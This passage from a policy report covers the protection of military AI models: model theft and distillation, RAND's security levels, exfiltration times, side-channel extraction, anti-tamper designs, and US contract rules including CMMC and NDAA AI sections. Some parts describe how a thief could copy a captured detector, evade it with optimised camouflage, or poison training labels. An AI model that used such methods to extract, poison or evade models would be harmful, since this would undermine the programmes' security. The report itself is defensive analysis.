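China's Commerce Ministry called the US accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It added that US developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard (National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026)). The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate when a company distils its own models. But the US complaint is largely about access through false accounts and in breach of the terms of use. Defending the technique doesn't address that complaint. It remains unclear how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models.

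This route matters more for the maintenance depot's language model, because an adversary can't send millions of pictures to a surveillance aircraft in service. A distilled copy of the commercial model would not contain the depot's fault reports, unless the supplier had trained the original on them, but it would still give an adversary a model to practise attacks on. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the commercial models that are fine-tuned for military use are publicly accessible, whether or not their makers release the weights.

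### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a security level (SL) for defending against each. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | multifactor login, basic access control |
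| SL2 | professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | routine operations by leading state agencies | hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while in use, four layers |
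| SL5 | the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | a completely isolated network for stored weights, eight layers |

RAND's security levels don't address insider threats until SL3, so a contractor could meet SL2 in full and still have little protection against an employee like Ding. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

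The levels summarise expert opinion rather than test results. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from the belief that SL3 would be enough against every attacker to doubt that any system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

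Estimates of developers' current security levels are mostly guesswork. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker notes that companies' levels are not public and says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own laptops, which would fail SL2's requirement to keep them on servers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first attempt to turn SL5, the top level, into detailed requirements. An essay published by the think tank IFP, from people who worked on RAND's levels, proposes a national "sprint" to reach it. These sources suggest that SL5 is still a goal, but none of them is an audit of any company.

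RAND wrote its security levels for very large models that answer queries over the internet. The detector on the aircraft is small and flies where no one can guard it, so some of the most useful measures don't apply to it.

### How long a copy takes to leave

Size is one of the protections that fail. Suppose a thief has found a way to send data out at 1 megabit per second without anyone noticing. A language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits, so the transfer takes

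1.12 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 1,120,000 seconds ≈ 13 days.

The compressed detector takes up 50 megabytes, or 400 million bits, and is gone in 400 seconds.

| Model | Size | At 1 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 16 bits each | 140 GB | 13 days | 3.1 hours |
| The same model compressed to 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | 3.2 days | 47 minutes |
| Onboard detector | 50 MB | 6 min 40 s | 4 seconds |

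If transfers are limited to 1 megabit per second, the theft takes thirteen days, which gives a security team a reasonable chance to notice. Without a limit, a model's size offers little protection. The hacker who stole data from the European Space Agency reportedly leaked more than 200 gigabytes. A thief can also compress the model before sending it, although this lowers its quality somewhat. The leaked Mistral model was a compressed version.

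RAND includes hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data at SL4, but its experts debated them heatedly. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The answer probably depends on who uses the model. If a planning cell ran the 70-billion-weight model on its own machines, and 50 people each received 50 tokens a second, they would need 10,000 bytes (80 kilobits) a second at about four bytes per token. Limiting outgoing data to that rate would stretch the theft to about 162 days without slowing the planners' work. A public service with millions of users would need far more capacity, and a thief could hide the stolen data in the traffic.

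No such limit can protect the detector. To make its transfer last 13 days, the programme would have to restrict the connection to about 360 bits per second, and a single 100-kilobyte picture would then take 37 minutes. An aircraft that sends live video at 5 megabits per second could send its own detector in 80 seconds. The programme therefore has to control who can read the file. Network limits also can't stop someone from copying a model to a memory stick, and even the 140-gigabyte model fits on a cheap one.

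### Taking a model from captured hardware

Someone who has the aircraft's computer does not need network access to steal the model. If the weights are stored unencrypted, an engineer can remove the storage chip and read it in seconds. If they are encrypted, the thief can try a side-channel attack, which involves measuring the computer while it runs. A chip's power use and radio emissions vary with the calculation it is doing, which can reveal information about the model.

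In *TPUXtract* (2024), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues recorded the electromagnetic emissions of Google's Edge TPU, a chip sold for running AI models in small devices, while it ran a model they treated as unknown. They worked through the model one layer at a time, comparing the recording with the emissions of candidate layers until one matched. They recovered settings such as the type and size of each layer with 99.91% accuracy.

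Those settings are the model's design, but the attack did not recover the weights, so a thief would still have to train the copy. The researchers also attacked a commercial chip on a laboratory bench, with no military shielding. RAND's experts were especially divided on how feasible side-channel attacks are. Smith and Ingram describe a stronger result, in which attackers recovered whole models from unencrypted traffic to a graphics processor.

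A thief may also be able to copy a model from a captured computer without breaking the encryption. Suppose the computer still starts up, unlocks its own weights and marks vehicles in any picture it receives. The thief could disconnect the camera, feed in images at 30 a second and collect a million labelled examples in a little over nine hours, enough to train a decent imitation. Encryption therefore protects the model on a lost aircraft only if the computer can't unlock the weights for whoever has it.

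### Protecting a model on an aircraft that may be lost

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone, that looked largely intact. Iran claimed its forces had taken control of the aircraft electronically, while US officials blamed a malfunction. Iran refused to return it and in 2014 showed what it called a working copy. Outsiders could not verify what Iranian engineers had learned from the onboard computers. The aircraft predates modern onboard detectors, but its loss shows that an adversary can obtain a drone in good condition before the owner can destroy it.

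The US Department of Defense has a formal process for deciding what needs protection. Its Instruction 5200.39 (2015) defines critical programme information as elements of a US capability that give US forces a technical advantage, and whose compromise would undermine that advantage. The definition covers hardware and software algorithms on the system or on its training and support equipment. Other rules protect programme data on contractors' networks.

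The programme team splits the system into parts and asks what an adversary would gain from each. It considers who might obtain each part and how, chooses protections to match, and records them in a programme protection plan. The team repeats the exercise as the design and the threat change. It also compares its protections with those of other programmes, because strong protection on one aircraft is wasted if another carries the same component without it.

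Whether the weights of the surveillance aircraft's detector qualify depends on the training data. If the engineers used public photographs of ordinary lorries, an adversary could build a similar detector, so the weights may not qualify. If they used secret footage to train it to find camouflaged missile launchers, an adversary could learn from the weights what the aircraft can and can't detect, so the team should probably list them. The class labels stored with the weights may also need protection.

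Once the team has identified such information, it designs anti-tamper protections, which DoD describes as engineering to prevent or delay an adversary's exploitation of that information. The goals include making it harder to develop countermeasures or alter the system. Delay is a realistic aim because the adversary has the hardware, a laboratory and possibly years. Typical methods include sensors that detect an opened case, coatings that damage a chip when someone removes them, and processors that decrypt data only inside the chip. DoD publishes the policy but not the designs or test results, so outsiders can't judge how long these protections would last.

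Erasing a key is much faster than erasing a model. The 50-megabyte file stays encrypted in storage, and a small protected chip holds the 32-byte key. If the chip wipes the key, the file becomes a meaningless string of bits, even though it is still on the aircraft. One workable arrangement would be:

1. The ground crew loads a fresh key before each flight.
2. The onboard computer decrypts the weights into its working memory and checks the programme office's signature.
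3. The chip erases the key, and the computer overwrites its working memory, if someone opens the case, if the operators send a command, or if the aircraft lands somewhere unexpected.
4. The crew erases the key after a normal landing.

Choosing the trigger is the hard part. Operators can't send a command to an aircraft they have lost contact with, so its computer has to act on its own. But drones lose contact fairly often and fly home by themselves, so an overly sensitive trigger would repeatedly wipe a detector that the crew still needs. A timer is a sensible compromise, for example one that erases the key if contact doesn't return within an hour. An attacker could disable the detector by jamming the link for that long, though the aircraft would keep flying.

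Overwriting the working memory also matters, because memory chips can keep their contents for seconds after losing power, or for minutes if cooled. A thief who reached a running aircraft might therefore recover the decrypted weights. None of these measures protects a copy of the same file on a maintenance laptop in an unlocked hangar.

### What the thief gains

Someone who steals a large language model avoids the cost of training it. RAND cites a reported $78 million in computing costs to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens with a finished model. A thief with the weights can also remove the supplier's safety restrictions and monitoring.

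A stolen detector saves an adversary far less. It is useful for what it reveals about the aircraft, including which vehicles the detector is trained to detect. The thief can run it on photographs of their own launchers under different nets and in different light to find which ones it misses. With the weights, they can also test whether a particular picture was probably in the training data, which might show where earlier flights had been.

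The thief can then prepare deceptive inputs offline. An army testing a paint scheme can use the stolen weights to calculate how each change to the pattern affects the detector's confidence, and try thousands of versions in an afternoon. Without the detector, it would have to wait for the aircraft to fly over and guess whether the paint had worked. Woo and Lee had access to their target model's weights when they designed their rooftop patches. The pattern would still have to work despite the effects of printing, weather and distance, which caused many of the patches in other tests to fail.

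A programme can reduce the damage from a stolen model by retraining. A new detector built from a different base model and fresh images may not share the old one's blind spots, although some attacks will probably still work. Retraining could take weeks, and the programme would then have to test the new detector and update every aircraft. A programme with good provenance records could start immediately, but only if it knew about the theft. It would easily notice an aircraft missing over hostile territory, but it might never discover a 400-second transfer from a subcontractor's server.

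## What US defence contracts require of every supplier that holds programme data

DoD imposes security duties on anyone who holds sensitive programme data, whether or not the programme uses AI, so they apply to a subcontractor that keeps a copy of the detector on its server. DoD sets these duties through standard contract clauses in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The main clause, 252.204-7012, goes into nearly every DoD contract except those purely for ready-made commercial products.

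### The safeguarding clause

The clause applies to covered defence information that resides in or passes through a contractor's computer systems, according to the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). In practice, this means CUI that DoD supplies for the contract or that the contractor collects or creates while doing the work.

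The contractor must provide "adequate security", meaning protection that matches the likelihood and potential harm of the information being lost, misused, or read or modified without permission. For an ordinary company network, the minimum is the 110 requirements of NIST's Special Publication 800-171, Revision 2, which are divided into 14 groups. Most are familiar office security measures. The company has to limit each user to the functions they need, use multifactor login, encrypt CUI when sending it, keep logs, escort visitors and wipe old disks. It also has to write a system security plan that describes the network and how it meets each requirement. NIST published a third revision in 2024, but DoD contracts still use the second.

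A contractor must report a cyber incident to DoD within 72 hours of discovering it, and weekends count. Incidents include potential harm to a system or its data, so the firm can't wait for proof that data was taken. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a theft that nobody notices doesn't trigger a report.

The contractor must also keep disk images of the affected machines and the relevant network records for at least 90 days after the report, in case DoD wants to examine them. It must send any malware it isolates to DoD's Cyber Crime Center. Preserving evidence could be difficult if the prime contractor trains AI on processors rented by the hour, because the host may have wiped the machines and passed them to another customer before anyone discovers the intrusion. The prime would need to agree with the host in advance which disks and logs to keep.

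Finally, the prime must put the same clause into every subcontract that involves covered defence information, and each subcontractor must do the same for the firms below it. A subcontractor reports incidents directly to DoD and gives the prime the report number. The clause doesn't oblige it to give the prime the details, so a prime that wants to know which images a thief copied should make that disclosure a term of the subcontract.

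### Cloud hosts, secret data and exports

A contractor that puts covered defence information on an outside cloud service must ensure that the service meets security requirements equivalent to the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the federal scheme for vetting cloud services. The provider must also follow the clause's rules on reporting incidents, handling malware, preserving evidence and giving DoD access for forensic work. These conditions would apply to the host that trains the surveillance aircraft's detector.

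DoD assigns an "Impact Level" to the services it uses itself. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified defence information and Level 6 covers information classified Secret, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon seeks new identity system as modernization gaps persist*. This scale would apply to a language model that a maintenance depot runs on government systems.

Classified work has a separate set of rules, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. The company needs a facility clearance, its staff need personal clearances and a need to see the material, and the government must approve each computer system before it holds classified data. A labelling firm without a clearance can't take classified footage, however good its network security is. The government sets out what is classified in a guide for each programme. The weights of a detector trained on classified footage should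 probably be treated as classified until the government decides otherwise, because attackers can sometimes recover training data from a model.

Export controls restrict who may receive technical data about military equipment. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover information needed to design, build, operate or repair items on the US Munitions List, which includes military uncrewed aircraft. Showing such data to a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States, and usually needs a State Department licence. US permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

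An ITAR exception lets companies store files on ordinary cloud services under certain conditions if the data stays encrypted from sender to recipient. This exception helps little with training, because the processors have to work on decrypted images. The prime would need a host whose administrators are all US persons, or one that can prevent any other administrators from accessing the data.

### The three levels of CMMC

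For years DoD mostly relied on contractors to report whether they met the 110 requirements, then it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check compliance. The scheme also covers federal contract information, which the Department of War's *About CMMC* defines as non-public information that the government provides or a company generates for it under a contract. This category is much broader than CUI and would include an unmarked delivery schedule.

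| Level | What the company holds | Requirements | Original plan for checking | Since 13 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | federal contract information | 15 | self-assessment every year | unchanged |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | for many firms, an outside assessor every three years from November 2026 | self-assessment every three years |
| 3 | CUI in high-priority programmes | the same 110 and 24 more | government assessment from November 2027 | suspended |

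The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and allowed self-assessment. At Level 2 the company enters its result in a DoD database and affirms every year that it still complies. It may leave some requirements unmet at first if it meets them within 180 days.

In the second phase, due on 10 November 2026, accredited assessors would have visited many of the companies that hold CUI. They would have read policies and technical records, interviewed employees and tested selected controls, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

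DoD suspended that phase on 13 July. It told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next scheduled modification. National Law Review points out that some suppliers will therefore have to keep meeting the old terms for a while. The safeguarding clause still applies in full. DoD can also assess selected companies itself. McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) reports that DoD will use a top-ten list of standards called "Brilliant at the Basics" as a practical benchmark.

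The suspension may change less for subcontractors than DoD intended. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, 23.3% of prime contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors and 39.5% were still deciding, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin employs CMMC assessors, so it has an interest in showing continued demand. Still, primes that must answer for their suppliers have good reason to want an outside check.

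### Whether the savings justify the pause

DoD's main reason was the burden on small companies. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* reports that she also cited "prohibitive compliance costs".

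The published figures support only part of this argument. DoD had estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance at up to $594,000. The two agencies counted different things, but by these figures the assessor's fee is about 5% of the total. Much of the rest pays for encryption, login tools, monitoring and staff, which companies holding CUI have had to provide since 2017. CSIS also separates the cost of assessment from the cost of compliance, and says that some critics conflate them. For a company that already complies, the pause saves at most $102,000 every three years, and somewhat less after it pays for a self-assessment.

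The shortage of assessors is a better argument for delay. In late 2025 there were only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. GAO, Congress's audit office, called on DoD in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) to deal with outside factors that could impede the programme. According to CSIS, GAO also warned against using waivers to handle the shortage, because they would undermine the purpose of the scheme.

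Critics of the pause argue that a company's assessment of itself is weak evidence. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) gives self-assessments a role but distinguishes them from independent checks. CSIS cites a 2022 review in which DoD's inspector general found that all ten research contractors it examined broke the NIST rules. The sample is small, and research contractors may not resemble aircraft manufacturers, but the result is hard to reconcile with a system that relies on trust.

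SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Davies has also said CMMC should be more dynamic and focus less on assessments at a single point in time. This is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years, and it applies equally to the three-year self-assessments that DoD has for now.

### What the task force proposed

A task force had 60 days, until mid-September, to review the whole scheme. It included officials responsible for purchasing, intelligence and legal matters, along with the Small Business Administration and the White House, and Davies promised to publish its report (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*, 2026). By 9 September DoD had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of them in favour of the pause. These responses aren't a reliable measure of opinion across the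 industry, because people who find a rule expensive are more likely to write in about it.

The details of those responses weaken the case against outside assessors. *CMMC Pause*, the security company Hive Systems' summary of Federal News Network reporting, describes internal DoD summaries of 997 responses. Some respondents complained about the cost of outside assessments, but respondents also often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about what they had to protect.

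In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, the steps include clearer CUI marking, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security schemes, a move to NIST's third revision, and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. At the end of October, these were still options, and DoD had set no new deadline.

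The pause was still in force on 18 November, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie, who heads a five-person company, had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, fix any problems and pay the assessor. He said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing such costs. Another witness, Allison Giddens, said manufacturers can't neatly remove the sensitive parts of an engineering drawing and still give a subcontractor what it needs.

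### Which parts of the aircraft's model need protection

Similarly, the prime contractor for the surveillance aircraft can remove the coordinates and altitude from a photograph before sending it to the labelling firm, but the photograph still reveals how much detail the camera can resolve.

The clause doesn't mention model weights. Its examples of technical information do include data sets and software code, and the rules on access apply when such information has a military or space application. On that basis, the programme's files would probably fall into these categories:

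| Item | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Downloaded base model and its public training photographs | unprotected, because they are already public |
| Secret mission footage | classified |
| Other mission footage | usually CUI, and possibly export-controlled |
| Labels and the list of vehicle types | usually CUI, or classified if the list itself is secret |
| Trained weights, full-size or compressed | CUI and probably export-controlled, or classified if they could reveal secret footage |
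| Training logs | CUI if they contain images, vehicle types or detection rates, otherwise federal contract information |

Logs are the easiest item to overlook. Training software often saves sample images and a table of accuracy for each class, and engineers may send these to an outside website that draws graphs. Such a table is small enough to email, and one showing that the detector finds 96% of lorries but only 58% of missile launchers under nets would be very useful to an adversary.

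### What the labelling firm has to do

Suppose the footage is unclassified but contains CUI and export-controlled technical data. The labelling firm would have to:

1. accept the safeguarding clause in its subcontract, and ask the prime which files are CUI if the markings are unclear;
2. meet the 110 requirements on every computer that stores or processes the images, and write a system security plan;
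3. assess itself, enter the result in DoD's database and affirm it each year, if the contract calls for CMMC Level 2;
4. assign only US persons to the work, or get an export licence;
5. report incidents to DoD within 72 hours and preserve the evidence;
6. put the clause into any subcontract under which another firm handles the images.

The security requirements for every computer and the export restrictions on foreign staff would probably rule out much of the commercial labelling industry, which often sends images to low-paid workers abroad. The cost could also rule out small US firms. At an assumed 50 cents an image, labelling 100,000 images would earn a firm $50,000, about a quarter of what Lattie's company was quoted.

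It is cheaper for the prime to keep the images on its own approved system and let the labellers work through a remote desktop. Their computers show the images and send back keystrokes and mouse movements, but never store a file. Under the CMMC rules, a computer set up this way can stay outside the assessment. Lattie and another witness at the November hearing proposed secure online workspaces of this kind. This arrangement would also make the whole dataset harder to copy, although a worker could still photograph the screen.

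CSIS reports that prime contractors also increasingly demand Level 2 even from small subcontractors whose work doesn't currently involve CUI, in case it does later. A firm that labels only public photographs for the same programme, for example, should need Level 1 at most.

### Pasting programme data into a commercial AI service

Suppose an engineer at the prime pastes the table of detection rates into a public chatbot to get help with a report. The chatbot runs on someone else's servers, so the prime has sent covered defence information to an outside cloud service. This is allowed if the service meets the FedRAMP and incident-handling conditions and the prime has approved it for CUI. A personal account on a consumer website almost certainly doesn't meet these conditions.

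The clause's definition of compromise includes disclosure to unauthorised people, so the prime should probably treat the paste as a reportable incident. The 72 hours would start when the prime discovers the paste, and it may never do so unless it monitors what staff send to such websites. The prime would need to preserve the engineer's computer and ask the provider to delete the text. It may not be able to check whether the provider kept a copy in its logs or used the text to train another model. If foreign employees of the provider could read export-controlled data, the prime may also have to disclose an unlicensed export to the State Department. If the table was secret, the incident would come under the rules for classified information.

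The closest public case involves cloud storage. In November 2026 two affiliated aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, paid $13 million to settle several allegations, including that they had kept CUI with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met these conditions (Steptoe, *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance*, 2026). The government did not allege a cyberattack or data breach, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). A contractor could therefore face a claim over its use of a chatbot even if nobody misused the text entered.

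### Tampering that the rules don't catch

NIST wrote the 110 requirements to protect the confidentiality of CUI, but some also make tampering harder. Access limits reduce the number of people who can change a label, logs record who changed it, and malware scans may catch a malicious model file. If an intruder altered images on the labelling firm's network, the firm would also have to report that as an incident.

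But none of the 110 requirements makes anyone check whether the labels are right, where the base model came from or whether the finished weights contain a backdoor. The firm could meet every requirement while the dishonest worker mislabels 100 images, because that worker is an authorised user doing the assigned job. The downloaded base model is public, so the rules for protecting CUI don't apply to it until the engineers train it further. A cloud host could satisfy FedRAMP and still tamper with the random numbers used in training. The clause covers only contractors' systems, so it doesn't cover the model after delivery, when it is on a government aircraft.

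Other DoD rules do address sabotage. The same part of the DFARS defines supply chain risk to include an adversary maliciously introducing an unwanted function into a system, and it lets senior officials exclude a supplier on those grounds. This power doesn't give the programme office a way to test a model. Congress has also ordered AI-specific security rules that could extend CMMC.

Restarting the suspended phase in its original form would not fix this. An outside assessor would test the labelling firm's logins, read its security plan and interview its staff, but would have no reason to check the labels against the pictures.

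## US defence rules written for AI systems

Congress began to address this gap in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. Three of its sections deal directly with securing or assessing AI models. They require the Secretary of Defense to produce policies and frameworks, but they place no new duty on a supplier until DoD writes one into a contract. In the meantime, programmes get permission to operate AI systems under DoD's general cybersecurity rules, with an advisory guide on applying them to AI.

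| Measure | Status | Whom it binds now |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1512, AI security policy | ordered by law, due 16 June 2026 | DoD |
| Section 1513, security framework for AI that DoD buys | ordered by law, no due date | DoD, and suppliers only once their contracts include it |
| Section 1533, assessment of models | ordered by law, due in stages until January 2028 | DoD |
| DoD Instruction 8510.01, authorisation of systems | binding | DoD and anyone who runs a system for it |
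| DoD's AI tailoring guide | guidance | nobody |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | draft | nobody |
| House provisions for fiscal 2027 | proposed | nobody |

### A security policy for the whole department

Section 1512 gave DoD 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), from AGORA's online archive of AI laws, lists seven threats that the policy must address. They are model serialization attacks (malicious code in model files, as in the pickle files on Hugging Face), model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and supply chain attacks. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, and training requirements for DoD staff.

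That list omits data poisoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places it under section 1512, but the term appears in section 1513 of the enacted text. The omission probably matters little, because poisoning by a dishonest labelling firm is a supply chain threat and the policy must also protect systems against corruption.

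DoD also had to review its own practices and report to the two armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in protection, assess the risk from AI software that staff use without authorisation, and state what further powers or money DoD needs. An honest account of those needs would show which parts of the policy DoD cannot yet carry out.

Section 1512 does not require DoD to publish the policy or the report, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether DoD met either deadline. A House bill from May 2026 refers to the policy, but the bill predates the policy's deadline by a month, so the reference is not evidence that the policy exists.

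### A security framework for the AI that DoD buys

Section 1513 matters more to suppliers because it requires DoD to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, and then to amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow it. The definition of covered technology in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) includes any AI system that DoD acquires and every component involved in developing and deploying it.

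| Covered component | Example from the surveillance-aircraft programme |
|---|---|
| source code | training scripts, and the software that draws boxes around vehicles |
| numerical parameters, including model weights | the detector, full-size and compressed |
| details of methods and algorithms | training settings and the compression procedure |
| data used in development | mission footage and labels |
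| software for evaluating trustworthiness | acceptance tests and any backdoor scanner |

This removes the doubt that the safeguarding clause leaves about weights. Including the evaluation software also makes sense, because an attacker who stole a scanner could test backdoors against it.

The definition of a covered entity is narrower, taking in only organisations that have a contract or other agreement with DoD under which they develop, deploy, store or host covered AI. The prime contractor clearly qualifies. The labelling firm and the cloud host have their contracts with the prime, so section 1513 doesn't clearly reach them unless DoD requires the prime to pass the terms down, as it does with the safeguarding clause. The maker of the downloaded base model has no contract with anyone in the programme, so DoD can at most hold the prime responsible for what it downloads.

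The framework must cover:

- risks posed to and by DoD's own workforce, including insiders, and the training staff need;
- supply chain risks, with counterfeit parts and data poisoning as examples;
- adversarial tampering with AI systems;
- accidental exposure or theft of systems or data;
- continuous monitoring, incident reporting and the management of security measures, along with an evaluation of commercial monitoring products.

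Unlike the 110 requirements for protecting CUI, this list explicitly covers altering a model as well as copying it. A framework that followed the list faithfully would have to address the threat from the dishonest worker at the labelling firm.

It is less clear how strict the requirements will be. Security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk if someone steals or tampers with the technology. DoD must also give priority to the "most highly capable" systems that may interest attackers most. Its most stringent requirements must provide protection similar to that for national security systems, which are the government's own systems for intelligence, command and weapons. The phrase "most highly capable" suits a large language model better than a 50-megabyte detector. If DoD ranks systems by general ability, the detector will come near the bottom, even though a backdoor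 in it could hide missile launchers from an entire fleet. Ranking systems by the damage a compromise would do seems closer to the section's purpose.

### The cost-benefit test

Before imposing requirements on suppliers, DoD must weigh their costs and benefits to the department, national security and US technological leadership. In particular, it must weigh reduced security risks against slower AI development and deployment. DoD must also tailor requirements as narrowly as practicable to what each company does, so a firm that only stores model weights should not face rules meant for a firm that trains models.

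For example, DoD could require a second firm to relabel a random tenth of the training images. For the surveillance aircraft, that is 10,000 images, which would cost $5,000 at 50 cents each. If a worker at the first firm had poisoned 100 of the 100,000 images, the sample would contain about ten of them, and the chance that it contained none would be 0.999^10,000, or less than 1 in 20,000. The two firms would also disagree on about 200 images through honest mistakes if each got 1% wrong, so someone would have to notice that about ten of the disagreements involved missile launchers and the same worker. Still, this requirement would probably pass the test easily. Requiring a mathematical proof that the cloud host ran the training correctly might not pass, because of the extra computation.

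Most cases will be harder to judge, because nobody knows how often attackers tamper with military models. If the chance of an attack on a given programme is 1 in 100, a measure that costs $1 million and always works is worthwhile only if an attack would do more than $100 million of damage. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the damage would have to exceed $10 billion. Section 1513 does not specify a threshold or method, so a Secretary could justify light requirements for the sake of speed or heavy ones for fear of sabotage.

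### No due date, and a suspended certification scheme

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or for the change to contracts. Its only fixed date was 16 June 2026, by which DoD had to update the congressional defence committees on its progress. DoD could meet that requirement by reporting that work had only just begun. The framework must include its own timeline and milestones, but DoD has no deadline for producing those either.

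Even after DoD finishes the framework, contract rules usually take a long time. DoD announced CMMC in 2019, and the first phase began in November 2025. An AI clause could move faster if it built on existing rules. Section 1513 directs DoD to draw on NIST's publications and, as far as feasible, to implement the framework as an extension of schemes such as CMMC.

DoD suspended outside CMMC assessments in July, which makes that plan more difficult. Section 1513 still applies, since a department can't suspend an act of Congress. But if DoD added AI requirements to CMMC today, most suppliers would assess themselves against them, and a company is much less likely to know whether its training data contains planted examples than whether its staff use multifactor login.

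The suspension also removed the obvious place for the strictest requirements, which was CMMC's Level 3. Government assessors check only that level, and it was the closest match to the protection that section 1513 requires for the most sensitive AI. DoD could wait until it has settled CMMC's future, or use its power to take "other similar action" and put AI terms into contracts separately. Separate terms would probably arrive sooner, but they would give suppliers two overlapping sets of security rules, which Congress was trying to avoid.

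Section 6601 of the same act directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. According to the Congressional Research Service, the guidance is to identify vulnerabilities in cybersecurity and the AI supply chain. Section 6601 doesn't make the guidance binding on suppliers.

### Assessing the models themselves

Under section 1533, DoD must also assess how well models work and how their makers documented and tested them. The department was required to set up a team led by its chief AI officer by 1 June 2026. The team has until 1 June 2027 to finish a standard assessment framework, and DoD must have assessed all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). DoD must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each stage but does not have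 to announce the completion publicly.

The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation requirements and security requirements. It must also let DoD reuse assessments by other agencies. The documentation requirements may be the most valuable part for a programme office, because they could make it mandatory for suppliers to say where every model came from, which is now voluntary.

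However, the surveillance aircraft's detector might escape the compulsory assessment, because a system counts as major only if it meets three conditions. It must support military operations or other DoD functions, have at least 500 users in DoD each year, and be part of, or materially affect, an information system whose compromise would have serious consequences. If 250 pilots, sensor operators and analysts see the detector's output, it would have only half the required users, while a language model that helps 600 depot staff schedule repairs could qualify. The number of users is a reasonable measure of how far a flaw in an office tool would spread, but a poor measure of the harm a flaw in a sensor would cause.

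An analysis in Lawfare warns that the framework may turn out less safety-oriented than the text of section 1533 suggests, because DoD's leaders have emphasised speed. On security, according to the analysis, their position is closer to the legislation. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth included AI "employed securely" in his account of responsible AI, which fits well with sections 1512 and 1513.

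### How a programme gets permission now

DoD Instruction 8510.01 requires every system, with or without AI, to have a valid authorisation before it operates. The tailoring guide that DoD issued in July 2025 explains how to apply that rule to AI. The guide is advice, and DoD organisations may meet the underlying requirements in another way. It doesn't apply to systems already in operation, though their owners should use it when upgrading them.

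For the surveillance aircraft, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. **Rate the possible harm.** The system's owner judges how serious a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be. Integrity probably comes first for the detector, because false results could mislead operators, while the aircraft can still fly and film if the detector stops working. The team should revisit the rating when it sees the outputs. A map of a month's detections, for example, may be more sensitive than any single picture.
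2. **Choose the controls.** The security team selects protections from a government catalogue and records any departures from the standard set in a security plan. The programme office puts the security standards its supplier must meet into the contract.
3. **Authorise the training environment.** The cloud host's machines need an authorisation of their own before the prime trains the detector on them.
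4. **Assess the model.** The team gathers evidence on the detector's source, training, scans and tests, along with a software bill of materials. If scans find serious flaws in the surrounding software, engineers fix them and then test the detector again, in case the fixes changed how it behaves.
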